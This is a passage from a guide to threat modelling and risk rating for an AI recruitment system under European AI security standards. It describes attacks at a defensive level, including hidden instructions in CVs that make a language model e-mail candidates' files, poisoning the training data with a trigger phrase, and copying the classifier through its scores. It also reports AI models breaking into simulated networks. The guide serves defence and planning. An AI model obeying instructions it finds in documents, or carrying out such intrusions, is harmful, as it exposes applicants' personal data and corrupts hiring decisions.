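*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires an inventory to include how assets depend on and connect to each other. If the publisher of the base model announces that someone tampered with it, the recruitment company needs to know at once which versions of the classifier came from that model.

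Employers have less to do while the company hosts everything. If an employer ran the system on its own premises, AESIA would expect the employer to identify the AI assets there and the staff who deal with them, as part of its general security policy.

### What inventories leave out

Developers tend to remember the model and forget what surrounds it. Five omissions are common, and each has recognisable signs:

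- The system prompt looks like a text setting, so nobody tracks it. One day the summaries change in tone, and no one can find out who edited the prompt. ETSI recommends an audit log of such changes.
- The inventory may list the database of applications but not the retrieval store built from it. The company deletes a candidate's application, and the candidate still turns up in searches. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes retrieval components and embeddings in its sample inventory for a chatbot.
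- Fine-tuning data ends up in copies on data scientists' laptops. OWASP AI Exchange points out that AI developers typically work with sensitive data, which conventional software engineers normally avoid.
- Logs of prompts contain the text of CVs. Support staff who have no access to the retrieval store can read the same personal details in the log.
- Evaluation sets seem harmless because they don't affect the model. But someone who can edit both the training data and the test CVs can plant a hidden rule and delete the tests that would reveal it. Test results then stay excellent while recruiters complain about strange scores.

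### Environment and circumstances

CEN-CENELEC distinguish between a system's environment and its circumstances. The environment is "all structural and long-term factors" that influence the system's cybersecurity, whether physical, digital or organisational. A note describes it as the "asset landscape" that needs protection. Circumstances are situational, short-term conditions that enable or shape risk.

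The recruitment system's environment includes the public portal, the shared retrieval store and the contract with the model supplier. Its circumstances might include the last day of a large hiring campaign, when uploads rise tenfold and nobody has time to check unusual ones. They might also include two weeks when an outside contractor has full access to the store to import a new employer's files.

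Article 15(5) requires solutions appropriate to the "relevant circumstances", which in ordinary language would include lasting facts, such as a portal being open to everyone. The draft's definition places that fact under the environment instead. But clause 6 has a heading on assets, so it presumably covers more than short-term conditions. The examples in Annex A may clarify this, though they are only advisory. The safest course is to record both lasting facts and short-term conditions.

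The distinction is still useful in practice. Lasting features go on the diagram, and each temporary condition gets an end date and a person responsible for ending it. The company might reasonably accept the contractor's account staying open for two weeks, but not for a year.

### Keeping the description accurate

Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only if it covers the system as it operates, not the simplified version in design documents. Suppose a developer spends an afternoon giving the language model a calendar tool to book interviews, and nobody updates the diagram. The model can now read recruiters' calendars, and the company has never considered what an attacker could do with that access.

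An engineer can find such gaps by comparing the diagram with the live system. The configuration may list a tool, or the network records may show a connection, that is missing from the diagram. If two engineers sketch the system from memory and their drawings differ, at least one drawing is out of date.

ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat threat modelling and risk management when a new setting or configuration option introduces security risks. It also requires them to assess the risks of any permissions the AI system has on other systems, and to grant only those it needs. The company could automate part of this with a script that compares the live tools, permissions and connections with the inventory and blocks a release if they differ. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, can help with checking the software and models. A script can't detect whether recruiters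 have stopped reading the CVs, so someone from the company will have to ask them.

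## Finding threats and vulnerabilities

Once the recruitment company has a diagram and a list of assets, it can go through its system and ask what an attacker could do at each point, which is the core of threat modelling. A team that only brainstorms tends to think of attacks it has read about recently, so most teams combine a method that covers the whole diagram with a catalogue of known attacks.

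### STRIDE

The best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose name is an acronym for six types of threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides it into four steps. The analyst first draws the data-flow diagram and writes down any security assumptions, for instance that the language model's supplier does not keep prompts. The analyst then looks up which threat types apply to each element of the diagram, uses checklists to turn those types into specific threats, and documents the results.

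| Threat type | Meaning | Applies to | Example in the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a user or program | Outside parties, processes | Someone applies in another person's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Processes, stores, flows | An intruder alters scores in transit |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | Outside parties, processes | A recruiter denies having requested an e-mail |
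| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | Processes, stores, flows | An intruder copies the prompt log |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | Processes, stores, flows | A flood of uploads stalls the portal |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access reserved for others | Processes | A recruiter obtains administrator rights |

The retrieval store is a data store, so the company would ask how someone could alter its contents, read them or make them unavailable. The orchestrator is a process, so all six STRIDE threat types apply. In a variant called STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst examines exchanges between elements instead, such as the orchestrator sending a prompt to the supplier.

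The method produces many threats, so Microsoft's guidance lets analysts reduce the work by treating similar elements as one. This shortcut is risky for AI systems. For example, the application database and the training data are both data stores and may hold the same CVs, but a false record in the database affects one candidate, while one in the training data can affect everyone the classifier later scores.

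STRIDE works well for the ordinary software around a model but less well for the model itself, because several attacks on models involve no forbidden action. Suppose a candidate rewords a CV until the classifier gives it a high score. The candidate has used their own name, changed only their own document and gained no new access rights. An analyst could call this tampering, but would be unlikely to find it by working through a checklist about unauthorised changes. Similarly, copying a classifier through its scores counts as information disclosure, but an analyst looking for leaks will probably think of stolen files before scores that the company shows on purpose.

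Going through elements one at a time also makes it easy to miss delayed attacks, such as a poisoned CV that enters through the portal and damages the classifier a year later.

Researchers have adapted STRIDE in response. *AegisShield* (2025) describes STRIDE-AI, a version for machine learning that Mauri and Damiani published in 2022. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reinterprets the six threat types for language models and matches the resulting threats to OWASP's categories where possible. A company can similarly keep the six types and add AI attacks to the checklists.

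### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from something the attacker wants and works backwards to the ways of getting it. STRIDE's checklists are themselves trees of this kind, and Scandariato and colleagues counted 12 in the method's reference book. A team can also draw its own for the outcomes it fears most. For the recruitment company, one such outcome is another candidate's file reaching an outside address:

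- Make the language model send the file. This requires all of the following:
  - A hidden instruction gets into the retrieval store.
  - A recruiter's search retrieves it.
  - The model obeys it, with the file within reach.
  - The orchestrator sends the e-mail without approval.
- Take the file from the prompt log, using a support employee's account.
- Trick a recruiter into forwarding it.

The first branch fails if any of its four conditions fails, so the tree shows the company where it could intervene. Fixing the language model would still leave two other routes open.

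Attack trees cover only the goals that somebody thought of. Analysts also often treat each step as either possible or impossible, whereas attacks on models succeed some of the time. If a hidden instruction works on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about an 87% chance of at least one success. The tree should therefore record how often an attacker can try a step.

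### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Catalogues supply the AI attacks that general methods leave out, and they suit different jobs.

MITRE ATLAS is a free knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies. It is most useful for tracing an attack from beginning to end, or for showing a sceptical manager that someone has already carried out such an attack.

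The OWASP AI Exchange covers classifiers as well as language models and connects threats to measures against them. Because the project helped draft the AI Act standards, it may be the closest free substitute for the examples of threats and vulnerabilities in Annex A of prEN 18282.

OWASP, a foundation for software security, also publishes a top ten list of risks for language model applications. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, weaknesses in embeddings, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. OWASP's separate list for agents covers problems such as hijacked goals and misused tools. The recruitment company should use both lists, even if it doesn't market its product as an agent, because its language model can send e-mail. Neither list helps much with the classifier.

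ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), usually known by its number, 27090, was published as a full international standard on 14 October 2026. It gives guidance to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), by the security firm IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages, which makes it easy to compare with an inventory.

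ISO/IEC 27090 fits well with prEN 18282, because CEN-CENELEC adapted its definition of data poisoning from an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 27090. But following ISO/IEC 27090 does not give a provider the presumption of conformity. IsecT also criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The AI Act deals with accidental faults separately, but the gap on insiders matters to a security team, because a data scientist with access to the training records could poison the classifier far more easily than any candidate could.

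### NIST's way of classifying attacks

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues helps a team find gaps in its list of threats, because it classifies attacks along several dimensions that the team can combine. It first separates attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, from attacks on generative ones, such as language models. It then classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

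The taxonomy places each attack in either the training or the deployment stage. The attacker's goal can be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, which here includes stealing the model. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, where someone gets around restrictions on what the model will do.

For predictive systems, the authors list six capabilities:

- Training data control means inserting or changing training records.
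- Model control means changing the model's parameters.
- Testing data control means altering the inputs that the deployed model receives.
- Source code control means changing the training software or the libraries it uses.
- Query access means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs.
- Label limit is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels on the training records.

An attacker may have full knowledge of the system (white-box), little or none (black-box), or something in between (grey-box). Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but it lets defenders test against the worst case. The recruitment company should assume at least grey-box knowledge, because it built its classifier from a base model that anyone can download and study.

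These dimensions help show how much an ordinary candidate can do. Candidates have query access because the portal shows scores, and testing data control because they write their own CVs. They also have some training data control, since the company reuses applications for training. They cannot set the labels, because recruiters decide who gets an interview.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond to a secret trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that this attack usually requires control over both training and testing data. The public portal gives outsiders this control, although a team might assume that only an insider has it. The label limit is a small obstacle, because an attacker could submit excellent fake CVs that all contain the same rare phrase and let honest recruiters label them as successful.

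The taxonomy's index also shows where one technique has several consequences. For example, it lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. A company that has recorded a misleading summary as this attack's only consequence should also consider its effects on availability and privacy.

The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly. The November 2026 draft of its successor, SP 2400-102, keeps the same dimensions and adds an index of attacks on agentic systems, according to NIST. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where NIST used to write "AI". It can still change, so the company could use the 2025 edition as its stable reference and also check its e-mail tool against the draft's index.

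No catalogue is complete, and Vassilev and colleagues say that theirs is not exhaustive. By July 2024 they had counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published since 2021. They also leave out conventional attacks on the servers and networks that AI systems run on.

### What clauses 7 and 8 require

Clauses 7 (vulnerabilities) and 8 (threats) of prEN 18282 both have headings for general requirements, an identification process and the scope of what to look for. Their last headings cover the links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures. Clause 12 has separate headings for documenting vulnerabilities and threats.

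Only these headings are public, but they suggest two lists with cross-references between them. The word "process" suggests that a provider will have to show how it searched as well as what it found. It is unclear exactly how the standard distinguishes the two lists, because the public definitions are alphabetical and stop at "integrity", before "threat" and "vulnerability".

Listing threats and weaknesses separately helps, since one weakness often enables several attacks. Because the language model tends to obey text in documents, a candidate can get a flattering summary and a stranger can get files sent out. If the company lists only threats, two teams might patch these separately without fixing the shared weakness. One attack may also need several weaknesses, and the company may be able to fix only one of them.

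The links to measures provide a further check. If a vulnerability has no measure against it, someone should have decided to accept it. If nobody can name the threat that a measure addresses, the company may be paying for a defence it doesn't need.

### Threats to the recruitment system

To build its list, the company could follow each flow across a trust boundary, apply the six STRIDE types, and then go through the catalogues for attacks that the types did not suggest. For each threat it should write down who attacks, where they get in, what weakness they exploit and what happens next. A first version might include these eight:

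| Threat | Entry point | Weakness exploited | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to get a favourable summary | Upload portal | The language model obeys text in documents | A recruiter interviews the wrong person |
| A stranger plants an instruction to e-mail other candidates' files | Upload portal, then retrieval store | The language model obeys text in documents; e-mails need no approval | Personal data leaves from the employer's own address |
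| A candidate rewords a CV until its score jumps | Upload portal | The classifier reacts to irrelevant wording; candidates see exact scores | An unsuitable candidate tops the ranking |
| Fake applicants send strong CVs that share a rare phrase | Upload portal, then training data | Nobody vets applications before training | Next year, anyone who uses the phrase scores highly |
| Someone tampers with the base model | Public repository | The company does not check the model it downloads | The classifier inherits hidden behaviour |
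| A rival submits thousands of CVs and records the scores | Upload portal | Candidates see exact scores; uploads have no limit | The rival builds a copy of the classifier |
| A recruiter retrieves another employer's applications | Recruiter's search | All employers share one store, and only a filter separates their files | Personal data reaches the wrong company |
| Someone uploads enormous CVs on closing day | Upload portal | CV length has no limit | Summaries stall and the supplier's bill rises |

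Six of these eight attacks start at the upload portal, which no conventional security tool would flag as faulty. The exact scores appear twice because they help both the candidate who games the classifier and the rival who copies it. A copy would make gaming even easier, because its owner could practise on it without uploading anything.

Each entry should be specific enough to test. "A stranger plants an instruction to e-mail other candidates' files" is a better entry than "prompt injection", which only names a technique, because testers can see what to try and developers can see what they must prevent.

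### How well STRIDE works

Several studies, mostly with students, have measured how well people find threats using STRIDE. None of the studies tested it on an AI system, so the results can show only how well the general method works.

Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students analyse an online publishing system over three years. The main part of the study covered 41 of them, in ten teams. The average team correctly identified 21 threats, missed 39 and listed 5 that were incorrect. Its precision (the share of listed threats that were correct) was 0.81, and its recall (the share of real threats that it found) was 0.36.

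The students found the method fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that spent longer did not find more. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had some security features, and their recall was 0.31.

Even these figures may overstate recall. The researchers counted missed threats against STRIDE's own catalogue, so a threat absent from it could not count as missed. For an AI system, recall against all real threats would probably be lower.

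*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared going through the diagram by element with going through it by interaction. Forty-five students, working mostly in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system. Neither variant was significantly better in precision or in correct threats per hour. The original experiment, with 110 students, had the same result but also found a significant difference in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure. Students in both experiments found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than other types.

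In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant designed to produce fewer threats. The researchers found no incorrect threats from either team, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats were too vague to judge, and the researchers left those out when calculating precision.

| Study | Participants | Correct threats per hour | Precision |
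|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, main part | 41 students | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Original experiment, by element / by interaction | 110 students | 4.35 / 3.27 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element / by interaction | 45 students | 2.5 / 3.57 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, STRIDE / eSTRIDE | Two industrial teams | 3 / 2.6 | 1 / 1 |

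The hourly rates are only roughly comparable, because the studies timed different tasks. Scandariato and colleagues' rate falls from 1.8 to 0.9 per hour once it includes the time spent writing up the threats. Still, a company should probably set aside days for a thorough analysis, and it shouldn't judge the result by the number of threats listed. One pair in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment listed 70 threats, of which 7 were correct.

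### Using language models to find threats

Language models are attractive for finding threats because they can produce a list in minutes, while people find only two or three threats an hour. The published evidence supports using a model for a first draft of the list.

*Auspex* (2025) tested an assistant that generates threat scenarios for a system. Six of eight experts said its scenarios reflected realistic threats. The main dissenting result was for a whole platform, while the assistant was built mainly for single applications. The experts judged only the scenarios it produced, so the result is weak evidence of how many threats it missed.

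Other studies have tested whether models can sort threats into the STRIDE types. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models classified threats to 5G mobile networks, and the highest accuracy was 72%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so current models may well do better. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compared general models with ones specialised in security and telecommunications, but used only six threats. Sorting threats is less important than finding them, because the company can still defend against a real threat that it has misclassified.

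*GARAGE* (2026) shows the limits of automation more clearly. It used a language model to draw up vehicle attack graphs, which map an attacker's possible routes. The model did well on general patterns of attack but poorly on steps that depend on how a particular vehicle works. For example, it covered only 15% of the material on execution, the stage at which an attacker runs malicious code. The study recommends using the model to propose scenarios and having experts judge which are feasible and which matter most.

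The same division would suit the recruitment company. A model would readily suggest prompt injection through a CV, but it could not take into account that data scientists reuse old applications for training unless someone had put that on the diagram. The threat model also amounts to a plan for attacking the product, so the company should treat it as confidential when deciding whether to paste it into an outside service.

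### Judging whether a threat model is complete

Nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, but a reviewer can quickly find some gaps by comparing it with other lists. Several of these comparisons show gaps in the company's list of eight threats.

Checking the list against the asset inventory shows that it has no threat to the evaluation set, the logs or the system prompt. Checking it against STRIDE shows that it also has no repudiation threat, one of the types students tend to miss. The company can fill two of these gaps with one new entry, in which a developer changes the system prompt to favour certain candidates and no record shows who did it. NIST's index includes another possible threat, membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The company may decide that this barely matters for its product, but it should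 write down the reason.

Catalogue coverage is easy to overrate because it is easy to measure. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) used OWASP's top ten for language models to assess how well different methods worked on generative AI in a smaller company. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a team can cover "prompt injection" with one shallow entry and never consider the e-mail tool.

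*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes testing threat modelling on applications with deliberate vulnerabilities, so that the right answers are known in advance. A common alternative is to compare the results with an expert's list, but that list will reflect the expert's blind spots. Matching the threats found to the known vulnerabilities takes judgement, because a threat in a design is more abstract than a flaw in code. The recruitment company could run a small version of this test: one engineer hides five weaknesses in a copy of the design, then counts how many the threat modellers find.

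It could also have two teams work separately and compare their results with a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 valid threats, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it probably found about half of all threats. That gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different threats, so about 5 are probably still missing.

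The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. If both teams use the same checklist, they will find and miss the same threats, so the estimate will be too low. It is better to give the teams different catalogues and to include someone on one team who knows how recruiters really use the product.

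## Rating the risks and deciding which to treat

The recruitment company now has more threats on its list than it can treat at once. To choose among them, it has to estimate how likely each is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It also has to decide how much risk it may leave in place and who is accountable for that.

### Clause 9 and the general risk process

Clause 9 of prEN 18282 covers this step, but only its headings are public. CEN-CENELEC lists general requirements, the "determination of cybersecurity risks relevance", and risk acceptance with a link to the system's risk control measures. The clause is about a page long, so it is unlikely to include a full scoring method. The provider probably has to decide which of the threats it has identified create a real risk in this system and pass those on to the next step. Clause 12 has a heading for documenting risks, so the provider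 should record the reasons for its decisions, including any decision to leave a threat out.

The results go into the process in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228. A provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and then judges the remaining risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and CEN-CENELEC note that a cyber threat can be one. A provider can therefore record the planted instruction that makes the language model e-mail other candidates' files in the same risk register as a classifier that underrates older applicants.

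The catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, eleven weeks after the date planned for prEN 18282. Providers may therefore have the cybersecurity standard for a while before the risk management standard that uses its results.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures. CEN-CENELEC require providers to set objective criteria for accepting this risk but do not specify acceptable levels. The headings of prEN 18228 put the policy for these criteria under management responsibilities, which suggests that the company's leadership must set them. The headings also separate the criteria for each residual risk from those for the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

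CEN-CENELEC define acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". That is a stricter test than whether the company itself accepts the risk. Applicants bear much of the risk here, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

The directors might decide in advance to tolerate an occasional flattering summary, provided that recruiters read the CV before inviting anyone. They might also decide that the system must not send a candidate's file to a stranger under any foreseeable attack. A named manager would then sign to accept the risk of flattering summaries, and the e-mail tool would need changes before launch.

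For that work, prEN 18228 has a "hierarchy of risk control". In product safety this usually means removing the danger through design if possible, then guarding against it, and relying on warnings only for the risk that remains. The company could remove the e-mail tool or make a recruiter approve each message. Either would be much better than a paragraph in the user manual about suspicious CVs.

### Two definitions of risk

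CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) contains both the AI Act's definition of risk, based on harm, and one adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, based on loss or disruption. The two can rank the same threats differently, because a note connects loss or disruption with harm "to an organization". prEN 18228 counts only damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights, including when damage to property causes either. It is not meant for risks that organisations face.

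| Threat | Loss to the company | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A rival copies the classifier | High, because competitors can sell the same scores | Low, because applicants' scores do not change |
| A candidate hides an instruction to get a favourable summary | Low, because employers seldom notice | Higher, because a better applicant may lose the interview |

It is safer to rate each threat for both the company's own losses and harm to people, and to treat it if either rating is high. A company that considered only its own losses would spend its money on stopping the rival. If it considered only harm to people, it might drop the copying threat, even though Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks. The company should also record when one threat leads to another, as when candidates practise on a copied classifier.

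The prEN 18228 definition also makes some threats harder to dismiss. CEN-CENELEC explain that reading someone's personal information without consent interferes with their privacy even if no damage follows. The company was inclined to ignore membership inference, but a current employer could use it to learn that an employee's CV was in the training data and infer that the employee had been looking for another job.

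### Why probability is hard to set

CEN-CENELEC define likelihood as the "chance of something happening" and allow a provider to express it in words or numbers, on objective or subjective grounds. An insurer can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but estimates of the chance of an attack are harder to keep accurate, because attackers study defences and can try again after failing.

Suppose 10,000 people apply in one hiring campaign and 0.5% of them hide an instruction in their CV. That makes 50 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, the company should expect one success on average (50 × 0.02). The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

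These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Applicants who try | Success per try | Tries | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 50 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 50 | 5 | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 2% | 10% | 200 | 20 | Almost 100% |

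None of these inputs looks absurd, yet the result ranges from 2% to near certainty. The result also depends on the period covered. Four campaigns like the one in the middle row would produce 200 tries and a 98% chance of at least one success, so the 64% figure means little unless the company specifies that it is per campaign.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which they may well not be. If all 50 candidates copy the same sentence from an online forum, and that sentence has a 2% chance of working on the model, they will either all succeed or all fail. The expected number of successes is still one, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 50.

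Attackers who adapt their wording distort the estimate more than attackers who only repeat their attempts. If the supplier of the language model sells access to the public, an attacker can test hundreds of wordings on it and upload only the best one. The company would see a single attempt, with a chance of success far above 2%. It should therefore use testing to estimate the success rate of attackers who have practised.

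### Matrices, attacker cost and ranges

Most companies start with a scoring matrix. The team rates each threat's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores and ranks the threats by the result. It can get through thirty threats in an afternoon without any data, and arguments over whether a threat scores a 2 or a 4 often bring out facts that nobody had written down. A matrix also suits harms with no natural unit, such as an unfair rejection.

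Multiplying likelihood by severity can mislead because the scores are labels. A flattering summary might get 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, while a leak of other candidates' files gets 2 and 4. Both score 8, though the directors have just said they will tolerate one and not the other. The bands are also wide, so if "very likely" starts at 60%, the 64% case and the near-certain case get the same likelihood rating.

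For deliberate attackers, it often helps to estimate the money and effort an attack would take. Suppose a rival needs scores for 20,000 CVs to make a useful copy of the classifier. With no upload limit, a simple script could collect them easily. A limit of five CVs per account would force the rival to create 4,000 accounts. The company can see what the limit achieves without guessing how many rivals are tempted. But it still has to compare the money and effort with what the attacker stands to gain, and that comparison doesn't work for a rejected candidate who only wants revenge.

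The third approach is to give each input a low and a high value, as in the table above. Unlike a single number, a range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and it helps the company see what to find out next. The company can measure the success rate before launch by attacking its own system, but it won't know how many applicants will attempt an attack until the system is live. However, a manager who sees "2% to almost 100%" may choose whichever end suits the launch date.

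An estimate with a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If a hidden instruction could send out other candidates' files, even a 2% chance per campaign justifies having a recruiter approve each e-mail, which takes seconds. For flattering summaries, the right decision may depend on where the true value falls in the range, so better estimates are worth getting. A matrix is good enough for the first sorting. The company should then work out ranges or attacker costs for the threats near the top and any others that its staff disagree about.

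### How AI has made attacks cheaper

Even a careful risk rating can go out of date when the system hasn't changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That range has stronger security than the simulated company and no deliberately planted way in.

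GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The fastest run cost about $50.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on a well-monitored company would probably cost more and might fail.

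Suppose that in December 2025 the recruitment company rated theft of the classifier's weights from its servers as unlikely, because "an intruder would need a skilled team and several weeks". That was reasonable when no model had completed even AISI's weakly defended network. A year later the reason no longer holds, so the company has to rate the threat again. It also has to rate again the threat of someone breaking into the public repository to tamper with the base model. The range results are much less relevant to hidden instructions in CVs, because that attack never required a skilled intruder.

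Extrapolating from past progress would not have solved the problem. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and that newer models have since surpassed the earlier projections.

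An attacker's chance of success also depends on budget. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that models got further into an attack as they used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. The price of a run depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a range test of the same size cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although a cheaper run does not necessarily get as far.

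DeepSeek V4-Pro has open weights, so attackers can run it on their own machines, where a supplier cannot enforce its safeguards. AISI found that two open models performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as leading closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions against using this result to predict how future open models will compare. But if the gap stays close to that size, open models will match GPT-6.2 Astra before the recruitment company's legal deadline in December 2027.

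What attackers can do still differs from how often they do it. As of 3 November 2026, British officials had seen software makers fix record numbers of vulnerabilities but had seen no corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks and said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements cover slightly different things, but a company that had waited for incident figures before raising its ratings would have raised them after the attacks had already increased.

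### Signs of a poor rating

The easiest sign of poor risk rating to spot is a register in which every risk is "medium". Nobody has to defend a medium rating, because it neither delays the launch nor looks careless afterwards, but it doesn't help the company decide what to fix first. A reviewer can ask the team which three risks it would treat if it had money for only three. If the team can answer, it has priorities that the register doesn't show.

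Another warning sign is a risk assigned to "IT" or "the security team". The owner should be a named person who can spend money or hold back a release. For the e-mail tool, that might be the head of product. A junior engineer listed as the owner only because they reported the problem can do little about it.

The last mistake is to give a rating no trigger for review, or only an annual date. Each rating should include the assumption behind it and the event that would prove that assumption wrong. For the classifier's weights, the entry might read: "Unlikely, because a break-in needs a skilled team. Review if a cheap AI model can carry one out."

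## Secure development and the supply chain

Most of the defences the recruitment company will choose depend on how it builds its software. For example, a check on the base model achieves little if developers can switch the check off unnoticed.

prEN 18282 leaves most of this subject to other documents. Its advisory Annex B has three headings on a single page: an AI management system, software engineering best practice in AI development, and AI considerations in the information security management system. They suggest that a provider should extend its existing processes to the people who train its models. That would be a big change for companies that review their engineers' code but not the scripts their data scientists use to train models.

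### EN 304 223

The most detailed free source on secure development for AI is EN 304 223, which ETSI (2025) published in December 2025. It has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It grew out of a UK code of practice, according to Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post from the government department that wrote the code.

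ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. The recruitment company has all three roles, because it trains the classifier, hosts the service and holds the old applications. An employer that ran the software on its own servers would become a system operator. These roles do not match the AI Act's exactly. A system operator is often a deployer under the Act, but it can become a provider if it changes the system.

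The standard is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it must meet every provision that uses "shall". Provisions that use "should" are recommendations.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document where the data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Record the web address and the date of collection |
| Outside suppliers | Carry out due diligence | Make sure the supplier follows the standard |
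| Testing | Test security before release | Use independent testers |
| Recovery | Write and test a recovery plan | Be able to restore a known good state |
| Updates | Provide security updates where possible | Test a major update like a new model |

Hall describes the requirements as clear and testable, but only some are. An auditor can easily check whether a developer has published hashes, for example. Other requirements are much vaguer, such as ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which doesn't set a level of resistance.

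ETSI allows non-public training data only in training and development environments, which is awkward for the recruitment company because the same CVs are also in the live retrieval store, where recruiters need them. A sensible reading is that the labelled copy made for training must stay in the training environment. Copies on data scientists' laptops would still break the rule unless the company secured those laptops as part of that environment.

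### NIST's framework and EN 40000-1-2

NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) observes that few models of software development cover security in detail. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of practices that a company can add to its existing process. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, which adds tasks and recommendations for developing AI models, such as confirming the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use.

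NIST lists SSDF version 1.1, from February 2022, and the AI profile, from July 2024, as final. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update published on 17 December 2025. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but the publication list does not show a final version. A company should check the current status before it writes a version number into a contract.

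The draft adds one practice on continuous improvement and another on reliable updates. NIST would prefer customers to control updates to their software. Employers can't control updates to a hosted recruitment service, so they depend more on advance notice, which ETSI requires system operators to give before updating a model.

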